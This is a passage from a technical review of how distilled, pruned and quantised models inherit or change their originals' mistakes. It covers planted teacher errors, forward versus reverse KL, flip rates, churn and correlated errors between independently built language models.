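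#### Mistakes removed and added

Distillation still removed more mistakes than it added in all 30 pairs. On average, the student made 130 fewer mistakes than the control on background jets that the teacher rejected, and 26 more on those that the teacher accepted. The next table shows averages over the five students, with the teachers listed from weakest to strongest. The last two columns give estimates of the share of the control's gap that distillation closed, using each teacher's reported error rate to work out how many background jets it accepted.

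| Teacher | Mistakes removed | Mistakes added | Gap closed, teacher right | Gap closed, teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | 85 | 43 | 50% | 24% |
| MIParT | 104 | 30 | 59% | 28% |
| L-GATr | 139 | 23 | 62% | 22% |
| L-GATr-slim | 140 | 19 | 60% | 18% |
| OmniLearned-S | 149 | 21 | 58% | 17% |
| ParT, pretrained | 164 | 21 | 57% | 21% |

Whether distillation appears to favour errors or correct answers can depend on how asymmetry is defined. For a student with a standard transformer architecture and the strongest teacher, distillation removed 203 mistakes and added 24. Adding the 24 mistakes raised the student's error agreement by about 8 percentage points, because the teacher made only about 310 mistakes. Removing the 203 raised its correct agreement by just 0.1 points, because the teacher correctly rejected about 200,000 jets. This transfer is strongly biased towards errors by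 the definition that Mason-Williams and colleagues use, but it favours correct answers, by about 67% to 23%, when measured by the share of the gap closed.

The column of added mistakes is better evidence of imitation than the column of removed mistakes. Anything that makes a student more accurate will remove mistakes, mostly on jets that a good teacher also classifies correctly. The students also learned from the true labels, and all five students of ParT, the weakest teacher, outperformed it, which they could not have done by copying alone. General improvement is much less likely to explain why a student starts making its teacher's mistakes. A deliberately planted error is an even clearer test of copying.

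Distillation did harm the students on one group of jets. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the top-quark jets by how much probability the strongest teacher gave to the right answer. In the lowest tenth, the teacher mistook about half the jets for background. The control students did better than the teacher on these jets, while distillation pulled the distilled students towards the teacher's mistakes.

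Distillation brought the smallest transformer, with about 1,200 parameters, no closer to its teacher's probabilities and did not make it more accurate. It moved L-GATr-slim, a student of another design with about 1,800 parameters, slightly closer to its teacher and made it more accurate. Stanton and colleagues had ruled out limited capacity as the main cause of low fidelity in their experiments, but their students were often as large as the teacher.

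### Whether closer imitation makes students more accurate

A student gains accuracy when it copies a correct answer that it would otherwise have missed, and loses accuracy when it copies an error in place of its own correct answer. Suppose again that it copies a share $p$ of the answers on which the control differs, regardless of which model is right. If the teacher's accuracy is $a_t$ and the control's is $a_c$, the student's accuracy changes by

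$$p\,(a_t-a_c)$$

Copying of this kind moves the student's accuracy towards the teacher's but never past it. When the teacher and control are equally accurate, copying has no net effect on accuracy. For example, the TinyImageNet student got about 167 more answers right than the control where the teacher was right, and about 147 fewer where the teacher was wrong. Its accuracy was therefore almost the same as the control's, but its fidelity was 6 points higher.

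The formula also suggests that imitation should help most when the teacher has learned from much more data than the student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* tested this by training pairs of identical students on part of the teacher's training set, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the true labels. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, the student trained on labels was 35.4% accurate and the distilled student 60.8%. With all the data, the accuracies were 74.4% and 76.5%.

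Across several datasets and training-set sizes, the distilled students that gained the most fidelity over the label-trained control also gained the most accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* therefore revises the earlier conclusion of Stanton and colleagues. Most of the improvement in accuracy accompanies closer agreement with the teacher, although students improved without ever matching their teachers perfectly.

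Part of this correlation arises because accuracy limits agreement. A student that is 35.4% accurate can agree with a teacher that is 74.4% accurate on at most 61% of pictures. At 60.8% accuracy, the limit is 86%. A student that became more accurate for any reason would probably agree more with the teacher. Comparing it with a second student distilled from an independent teacher, as in the 2021 experiments, would show how much of the extra agreement is specific to the first student's teacher.

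*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* also included a control with smoothed labels, which spread some probability evenly over the wrong answers. When students trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, smoothing raised accuracy by 0.4 points and distillation raised it by 25.5. The teacher's probabilities clearly carried useful information that a uniform target lacks. Discouraging overconfidence may explain much of distillation's benefit when the student has as much data as its teacher, but not when data are scarce.

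The results were different for language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks in mathematics, common sense and following instructions. The smallest models improved by up to 10% on average, and the 7-billion-parameter models by about 1.3%. On all six sets of maths problems, students that agreed more with their teacher's final answers tended to do worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on two sets, at −0.63 and −0.37. On the commonsense tasks, no correlation was significant.

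These correlations do not show that imitation is useless. "Performance" here appears to mean the improvement from distillation, because by the same measure larger students did worse on most tasks. The researchers also pooled students of different sizes, and both improvement and agreement varied with size. They correlated performance with agreement itself, whereas *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* used the increase in agreement over a matched control. The students did depend on their teachers' outputs, since a student's performance could drop by as much as 40% if its teacher had not first been fine-tuned on the type of task.

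Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that students and teachers wrote before their answers, using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. Distillation made the students' reasoning more like the teacher's, but students with more similar reasoning did not do significantly better on any of the maths tasks. BLEU mainly measures wording, and two models can describe the same steps differently, but a second measure based on similarity of meaning gave nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.97). Comparing mistakes in longer answers would also require checking whether student and teacher go wrong at the same step, which neither measure does.

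## Planting an error in the teacher to see whether it is copied

When a student makes the same mistake as its teacher, it may not have copied it. Control students show how often that happens, but researchers can remove most of the doubt by training the teacher to make a mistake that students hardly ever make on their own. Because they know how often the teacher makes this mistake and how often the student made it before distillation, they can directly measure how much of the error the student copies.

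### A misspelled word in Shakespeare

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained Nano-GPT, a small language model, on a copy of Shakespeare's plays with every "the" changed to "tha". They then used this model to teach students that trained on the unaltered text. The table shows how often each model completed "th" as "tha" or "the" on unaltered test passages. As before, $\alpha$ is the share of the loss devoted to imitation.

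| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent control | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.9$ | 436 | 344 |

The control's 106 "tha" completions are probably the beginnings of words such as "that", so only the excess over 106 is evidence of copying. Distillation closed 95% of the gap between control and teacher at $\alpha=0.9$, 27% at $\alpha=0.5$ and none at $\alpha=0.1$. Two other teachers gave similar results. A control trained on a uniform target at $\alpha=0.9$ wrote "tha" only 127 times, so the weaker influence of the true labels explains little of the increase.

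### An error in a fifth of the teacher's lists

The Nano-GPT teacher preferred the misspelling most of the time. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a rarer error in larger language models. The models received eight items, such as products or reviews, and had to return a list of eight scores in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers fine-tuned teachers on lists, a fifth of which stopped after the seventh score. The teachers then closed the list early on 19% to 22% of their samples. Before distillation, the students did so on at most one sample in 808.

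The students learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The training loss can compare the two models' probabilities in either direction:

- **Forward KL**, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$, weights each token by the teacher's probability. It penalises a student that neglects what the teacher would write. The distillation losses in the previous sections use this direction.
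- **Reverse KL**, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$, weights each token by the student's probability. It penalises a student that writes what the teacher would not.

Li and colleagues trained each student both ways, for 42 steps each way, with the same prompts and learning rate. They then drew four answers per held-out prompt and counted the lists that ended one item early.

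| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Student's rise, forward KL | Student's rise, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | 13.4 points | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3, 3B from 8B | 21.8% | 19.6 points | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | 19.7 points | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B from 9B | 22.0% | 16.4 points | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B from 9B | 22.0% | 14.8 points | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7B from 32B | 20.8% | 23.4 points | 0 |

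The students did learn other things under reverse KL. Across the rest of the Qwen3 student's output, divergence from the teacher fell by 8.8%, with most of the drop on the scores. At the point where the list could close early, divergence fell by less than 1%, compared with 72% to 80% under forward KL.

The result did not depend on how often the teacher erred. With a Qwen3 teacher that closed early on 78% of samples, forward KL raised the student's rate by 63 percentage points, while reverse KL still left it at zero. Forward and reverse KL differed in the same way when the error was a repeated item ID or a wrong number in a database query. A test on extracting names from text was inconclusive because even forward KL produced the error in only 0.6% of samples.

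#### Copying the failure without copying the wrong answer

In another test, the teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after a database query when it should have stopped. It did this on 14.4% of samples, and students trained with forward KL wrote something after the query on 25.2%. None of those 1,444 samples contained the teacher's sentence, so the students had learned to keep writing but not what to write. Transfer would therefore look strong if any failure counted, but absent if the student had to give the same wrong answer as the teacher.

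Forward KL trains the later words of the sentence only where the student has already begun to write it, which almost never happens at first. By contrast, a student that already added the sentence on 2.6% of samples rose to 8.8% under reverse KL, and 500 of its 503 errors contained the teacher's exact words.

### Why a rare error moves slowly under reverse KL

Suppose that after the seventh item a model can only close the list or continue. The student closes it with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. The two losses are

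$$L_{\text{fwd}}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \qquad L_{\text{rev}}=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Training adjusts logits, not probabilities. The difference between the student's two logits is its log-odds of closing, $z=\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating each loss by $p$ gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{fwd}}}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)} \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{rev}}}{dp}=\operatorname{logit}p-\operatorname{logit}q$$

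A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so both derivatives must be multiplied by $p(1-p)$ to get the slope in $z$. Under forward KL this factor cancels the denominator. Under reverse KL it remains. A training step moves the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions, which doubles the change in their difference. With learning rate $\eta$, the log-odds therefore move by

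$$\Delta z_{\text{fwd}}=2\eta\,(q-p) \qquad \Delta z_{\text{rev}}=2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\operatorname{logit}q-\operatorname{logit}p)$$

For a teacher at $q=0.2$ and a student at $p=0.0007$, the forward push is $2\times0.1993$, or 0.399 per unit of learning rate. The log-odds differ by 5.88, so the reverse push is $2\times0.0007\times5.88$, or 0.0082, nearly 50 times smaller. The true ratio was probably larger, because 0.0007 matches a single error in 1,424 samples, and a later count over 300,600 samples gave a rate of 0.011% for the Qwen3 student. At that rate the reverse push would be only 0.0017.

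Both formulas equal zero only when $p=q$, so both losses should eventually bring the student to the teacher's error rate. Their speeds differ when the student's rate starts near zero.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) derived the same factor independently in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*. Li and colleagues report that when they told a teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained on their own outputs also reasoned in Spanish if trained with forward KL, but not with reverse KL.

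### Changing the gradient at one decision

The formula suggests that the size of the gradient matters at the moment when the list can close. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the gradient only at that moment. They used a version of reverse KL that scores every token in the vocabulary, so the error could affect training even if the student never sampled it. With this version alone, Qwen3 students produced the error in 2 of 4,000 samples and Llama students in none of 2,424.

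They then scaled reverse KL's gradient at the decision up to the size of forward KL's, without changing its direction. The error appeared in 818 of the 4,000 Qwen3 samples (20%) and 584 of the 2,424 Llama samples (24%).

If closing and continuing were the only options, the two gradients would differ only in size, and rescaling reverse KL would make it identical to forward KL at that decision. The test is therefore close to applying forward KL at one decision and reverse KL everywhere else. A gentler version, which tripled reverse KL's own gradient at the decision, gives a better idea of how narrow the margin was. It raised the number of Qwen3 samples with the error from 0 to 173 of 2,400 (7.2%), with almost no change in the size of the overall training step.

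Reducing forward KL's gradient at the decision to the size of reverse KL's gradient lowered the error rate from about 17% to 9% for Qwen3 and from 21% to zero for Llama. Gradients at other positions must therefore have contributed to the error in Qwen3. Making the whole training step larger did not have the same effect as enlarging the gradient at the decision. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the Qwen3 student's weights slightly more than forward KL did, but it raised the error by 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL.

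### Where the formula fails

The formula predicts which loss passes on the error and where the student ends up, but not how fast it gets there. Li and colleagues fitted the formula's one free constant on a separate experiment, then compared its predictions with the rise they observed in Qwen3 students after 42 steps of reverse KL.

| Student before distillation | Predicted rise | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|
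| Almost never errs | 1.7 points | 0 |
| Almost never errs, ten times the learning rate | 9.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Errs on 1.3% of samples | 18.9 points | 19.8 points |
| Errs on 3.8% of samples | 16.9 points | 16.5 points |

It also fails on individual lists. Lists that the student was initially more likely to close early should have changed much more than the others, but the size of the change was nearly unrelated to that initial probability.

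The derivation assumes that training can adjust each logit separately. In a real network all positions share the same weights, so an update at one position also changes the others. *STEPS* (2026), which derives similar formulas for another distillation method, warns that these formulas describe single logits and do not determine the direction of an update to shared weights.

### Longer training and students that already err

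Forty-two steps is a short run. When Li and colleagues trained eight Qwen3 students with reverse KL for 210 steps, three acquired the error and ended with error rates of 17% to 20%, close to the teacher's. The other five stayed at or below one error in 800 samples. No student was near the average of about 7%, so such results need to be reported run by run. With the same task and training recipe, two of eight Olmo 3 students acquired the error, but only one of 24 Llama students did. Li and colleagues could not explain this difference.

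A student that already makes the error, even very rarely, can learn it much sooner. Reverse KL raised the Qwen3 student's error rate by 11.7 points in 42 steps when the initial rate was 0.11% of samples, but by only 1.0 point when it was 0.05%. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

A small test can easily miss error rates this low. A student that errs on 0.11% of samples would make no errors in about 41% of tests with 800 independent samples. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent samples without an error.

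A student can also pick up a rare error from the teacher while training corrects a common error of its own. Li and colleagues prepared a student that often ran past the end of the list but never closed it early. Training with reverse KL on the teacher with the planted error corrected the overrun, but the student began to close the list early on 9.0% of samples. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun just as well and raised early closing by less than 0.1 points. The slow transfer may also not apply to ordinary writing habits. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the update budget, students adopted most of the teacher's characteristic phrases, including some that never appeared in 1,024 samples of their earlier writing.

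In these experiments, avoiding the error meant little or no loss of quality. For each of the 21 forward-KL checkpoints that made the error on at least 5% of samples, Li and colleagues found a reverse-KL checkpoint that made it far less often and whose quality was at most one point lower. Choosing between forward and reverse KL is harder in general. Piskorz and colleagues found that average accuracy on three reasoning tasks stayed between 71% and 73% under forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% under reverse KL, depending mainly on the learning rate. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) chooses forward KL because reverse KL's gradient vanishes for tokens that are rare under the student. This vanishing gradient delays the copying of a teacher's errors, and it might also delay the learning of the teacher's useful skills, which Li and colleagues did not test.

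### Errors that appear only in sampled answers

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. An error with a probability of 20% never appears in greedy answers if the correct token has the other 80%. After training with forward KL, the Qwen3 students closed the list early in 13.4% of sampled answers, but 99.7% of their greedy answers were valid. Greedy decoding revealed some damage in the Llama and Olmo 3 students, whose share of valid greedy answers fell from 95.3% to between 89% and 94%.

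The teachers' greedy answers were also valid. If an experimenter compared only the most probable answers, as most of the circuit studies do, the teacher would make no planted errors on the test. Agreement on planted errors would then be undefined, even though both models make the error regularly in use.

Sampling limits how closely even a perfect copy can match the teacher item by item. If every list had a 20% chance of closing early, a perfect copy would repeat only about a fifth of the errors from any one run of the teacher. For such errors, it is better to compare how often the two models err over many samples, or the probabilities they assign to closing the list early.

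How invalid answers are scored also affects which checkpoint is selected. Li and colleagues examined 13 groups of checkpoints that each included a healthy and a failing one. When they scored only the rankings in readable answers, the best-scoring checkpoint was a failing one 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice, because this score left out the answers that failed. When they counted unreadable answers as zero, the best-scoring checkpoint was never a failing one.

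### When the teacher does not know part of the task

A planted error is a known fault in the teacher, but in practice the faults are often unknown. A teacher may be wrong because it cannot represent something the task depends on. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses this case mathematically, using small two-layer networks that output a number.

Their model has a true rule $t_0$, a teacher $t$ and a student $s$. The true rule depends on a hidden factor that is missing from the teacher. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs. Two errors describe the result:

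$$E_{\text{imitation}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)^2] \qquad E_{\text{true}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(t_0-s)^2]$$

Training depends only on $t-s$, which does not contain the hidden factor. Hara and Hino prove that making the factor stronger raises the true error but does not affect the student's training or its imitation error. An engineer who watched only the imitation error would see the same successful run whether the teacher had missed something minor or important.

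Expanding the squares gives the difference between the two errors:

$$E_{\text{true}}-E_{\text{imitation}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(t_0-t)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(t_0-t)(t-s)]$$

The first term is the teacher's own error. The second is zero when the student copies the teacher perfectly, so a perfect copy has exactly the teacher's error. In the most complex case that Hara and Hino computed, with the strongest hidden factor, the difference was about 0.27. Enlarging the student hardly reduced this difference, although larger students imitated the teacher better.

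Random faults in the teacher are less harmful than a missing factor. Hara and Hino cite earlier models in which noise was the teacher's only fault, and a student with a suitable learning rate could outperform the teacher. A student can average out noise over many examples, but it cannot recover a factor that never appears in the teacher's outputs.

A teacher language model can mislead its student even when no one has planted an error in it. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found tasks on which the teacher rated a wrong solution above a correct one more than half the time. The theory leaves out the true labels, and a student could learn from these what its teacher had missed.

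## Pruned and quantised copies that change individual answers

A compressed copy starts with the original's weights. Pruning often removes the smallest weights, which should matter least. Quantisation leaves only 256 possible values for each weight at 8 bits, or 16 at 4 bits. Some methods also round the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. These changes shift the logits slightly on every question, which changes some answers.

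Suppose a full model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its compressed copy gets 50 of those wrong (5% of all items) but corrects 50 of the full model's errors (another 5%). Accuracy is still 70%, although 100 outcomes have changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. If $L$ is the share of items that go from right to wrong and $G$ the share that go from wrong to right, then

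$$\text{flip rate}=L+G \qquad \text{change in accuracy}=G-L$$

Here the flip rate is 10% and the change in accuracy is zero.

### Why losses and gains cancel

Dutta and colleagues tested five chat models that were current in 2024: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Yi with 6 and 34 billion. They applied six quantisation schemes to most of them. Accuracy usually changed by less than 2 points, while flip rates reached 13.6%. Harder tests produced more flips. With bitsandbytes 4-bit quantisation, the rate was 5.7% to 10.9% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and 3.8% to 6.7% on an easier test of physical common sense. Pruning also caused flips, which rose steadily as the researchers removed more layers or weights from Llama 2 13B, even at early stages where accuracy had not changed.

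The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama 2 70B gained enough right answers on MMLU to offset most of those it lost, even though a wrong answer that changes can move to either of two other wrong options. Out of every 1,000 questions, the original got about 632 right. The copy changed 32 of those answers (5.0%) and 49 of the 368 wrong ones (13.2%). Wrong answers changed more often because their margins were smaller. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected from random choice, so the copy gained 24 right answers and lost 32.

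Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are evidence of damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. When GPT-4 graded replies to 80 two-turn prompts, Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 and its quantised copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But some copies of smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading.

### Flips without compression

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that flips also occur without compression. This matters little for the MMLU results, because one 8-bit scheme flipped only 0.3% to 1.4% of outcomes, so few flips can have had other causes. It matters more for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where the models write out their working. Copies made with 8-bit bitsandbytes flipped 12% to 14% of outcomes there, and only rerunning the original model could show how many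 of those flips compression caused.

Two studies from November 2026 include such reruns. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose from fixed options and counted any changed answer as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another. The table shows the range of flip rates on 2,400 questions.

| What changed | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
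|---|---|---|
| Server restarted | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Different software or batch size | 0.25–0.42% | 0.54–0.67% |
| 8-bit copy | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit copy | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

The 4-bit copies changed clearly more answers than noise did. The 8-bit copies usually did too, but the smallest 8-bit effect on the smaller model was 21 changed answers, compared with 20 from restarting one of its 4-bit copies. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy of the 27-billion-parameter model turned 436 right answers wrong and 430 wrong answers right, a net loss of six correct answers.

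In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 3,380 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72% of outcomes, and storing the weights in 8 bits flipped 3.38%. Rane also used a mode in which other requests in a batch cannot affect an answer. In that mode, the uncompressed model repeated every token exactly, and 8-bit weights still flipped 3.43% of outcomes. Subtracting 1.72% from 3.38% therefore underestimates the effect of compression alone, probably because noise and rounding change the result of many of the same near-ties.

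#### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A copy can have a high flip rate without being worse than the original. If compression leaves accuracy unchanged, each flip is as likely to fix an error as to introduce one. Kübler and colleagues therefore use a version of McNemar's test, which checks whether new errors make up more than half the flips by a wider margin than chance would explain. The test excludes items that both models get right or both get wrong.

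*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested compressed copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 67 tasks that required software tools. The 3-bit copy failed on 7 tasks that the 8-bit copy had completed and completed 8 that the 8-bit copy had failed, a flip rate of 22% with no sign of lost ability. The 2-bit copy lost 21 tasks and gained one. Small losses can also be real. Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama 3.1 8B (p-value about 0.00002).

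*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) shows that the number of changes is a poor guide to their effect on accuracy. Two methods of pruning Gemma 3 4B changed the most probable next token at nearly the same rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Felicio also measured which statistic best predicts the number of changed tokens, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities, was the best predictor. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation. KL divergence ranked copies well when they came from the same model and were tested on the same text, but across different models and texts it ranked about 11% of pairs in the wrong order.

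#### Reasoning models

Most results for reasoning models, which write long derivations before they answer, cover only accuracy. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found 8-bit quantisation lossless and 4-bit weight quantisation nearly lossless in distilled Llama models. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a 4-bit copy and its original both scored 45.6% on competition mathematics, but on difficult science questions the copy scored 58.1% and the original 50.0%. At least 8% of outcomes on the science questions must therefore have changed. Rounding seems unlikely to have added scientific knowledge, so much of the difference may be noise.

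Noise is more likely to change the outcome of a longer answer, because one different token can alter the rest of a derivation. On competition-style mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, Rane found that changing settings that should not affect the output flipped 4.5% to 6.5% of outcomes.

### Which items change

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and found the label each group of 30 gave most often to each image. They counted an image as affected if this label differed between the pruned and unpruned groups.

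| Networks | Accuracy | Affected images | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |

Rounding to 16 bits barely affects a network, so the first 2,000 or so images probably reflect ordinary variation between groups of networks. Only the heavier pruning clearly exceeds that level. It also affected classes unevenly, and those that got worse lost much more on average than the others gained.

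The affected images were often ambiguous. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. The participants judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, and several objects appeared in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. Blur and similar faults were about equally common in both groups.

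Evidence that pruning harms rare cases is weaker here. Unusual depictions such as cartoons made up 5.8% of affected images and 3.4% of the others. An unpruned network was right on only 40% of the affected images, but this is partly because the researchers selected images on which two groups of networks preferred different labels, and at most one of those labels can be correct. Some of the "forgotten" images were also mislabelled, so a changed answer was not always worse.

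In language models, too, answers to uncertain items are the most likely to change. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to prefer the better ones. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, it found that at least 88.9% of changed preferences had score margins no larger than twice the typical shift from quantisation.

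*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantised copies with their originals on tests of social bias. Answers with high uncertainty were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. On two tests with fixed options, 13% to 14% of answers changed even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, which the average did not show.

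### New errors after a model update

Companies face a similar problem when they replace a deployed model with a newer one. Predictive churn is the share of items on which the two models disagree. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%, as *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) points out.

An update is supposed to correct errors, so its developers worry mainly about negative flips, the items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all items that are negative flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate to get the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. In the example with 1,000 questions, the negative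 flip rate is 5%, and 50 of the copy's 300 errors (17%) are new.

One remedy is to distil the old model into the new one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. However, a strict limit also keeps the new model from correcting the old one's errors.

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) instead proposes keeping both models and combining their predictions. This reduced churn more than existing methods and was more efficient than an ensemble of many networks, but it still requires two models instead of one.

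Compressed copies involve similar trade-offs, because keeping them closer to the original takes extra training or less compression. According to Felicio, Google DeepMind's extra training of its quantised Gemma 3 models cut the number of changed tokens to 55–77% of the number under ordinary quantisation. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a copy of Qwen3-8B that chose the same next token as the original more than 96% of the time on sample responses, but it used 5.70 bits per weight instead of the usual 4.

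### Whether a copy keeps the original's errors

Like error consistency, the flip rate does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues excluded these changes because free-text answers rarely match word for word, and because users may care less about them. Counting them would have raised the number of changes on MMLU by 43%.

*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) studies models that discard parts of an image to save computation. It counts items that are wrong both before and after pruning, but does not distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a different one.

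Dutta and colleagues also published the share of right MMLU answers that changed and the share of wrong ones that changed, which gives both kinds of agreement directly. Each cell in the next table shows correct agreement, then error agreement. The first column of results combines their figures for accuracy, flips and all changed answers.

| Full model | GPTQ, 8-bit weights | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit weights | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
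|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.4% / 98.9% | 95.3% / 92.1% | 90.7% / 84.7% | 87.2% / 80.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.7% / 99.0% | 96.8% / 92.3% | 93.9% / 85.6% | 91.3% / 83.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.8% / 99.3% | 97.0% / 92.8% | 96.3% / 90.5% | 95.0% / 86.8% |
| Yi 6B | 99.0% / 96.2% | 97.2% / 90.9% | 91.4% / 79.3% | 89.7% / 76.1% |
| Yi 34B | 99.3% / 96.9% | 98.4% / 92.2% | 94.2% / 81.6% | 94.0% / 80.6% |

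These copies repeated at least three quarters of their originals' mistakes. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama 2 70B repeated 86.8% of the original's errors, corrected about half of the rest, and replaced the others with different mistakes. An unrelated model with the same accuracy as the copy would have repeated about 12.5% of the original's errors if it chose evenly among the wrong options when it erred.

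Error agreement was lower than correct agreement in every case. The same was true of most circuits on the indirect object task, but the gap there was much larger. Smaller margins on wrong answers may explain the entire gap here. Testing this would require comparing right and wrong answers with equal margins, as Zhang and colleagues did for circuits.

High agreement on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to answers a model has to produce itself. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) started with questions that an unpruned model answered correctly both with and without answer options. After aggressive pruning, the model often still picked the right option but could no longer give the answer on its own.

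## Mistakes shared by models that were not copied from each other

Models that different companies built separately often miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers, and a test for copying has to allow for this. The baseline used for the compressed copies does not, because it assumes that an unrelated model makes its errors on random questions and chooses evenly among the wrong options.

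### Agreement between existing language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 open models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They then used regression to estimate how this rate varies with the features of a pair.

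| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Matching wrong answers if models chose at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Matching wrong answers, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | not available | +7.6 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more. But common origins explain only part of the agreement. For two Hugging Face models of average size and accuracy, with different developers and architectures, the regression predicts 39.8% agreement, still three times the random rate.

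On HELM, how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both miss depends more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. For two models from different companies, the predicted rate is 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. In the running example of 1,000 questions, the simplified model gives the full model's wrong answer on 45 of the 60 questions that both miss, or 75%. Two accurate models with no known connection could match about as often.

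Some of these pairs may have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. By the same measure, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama 2 70B matched its original on only about 93%.

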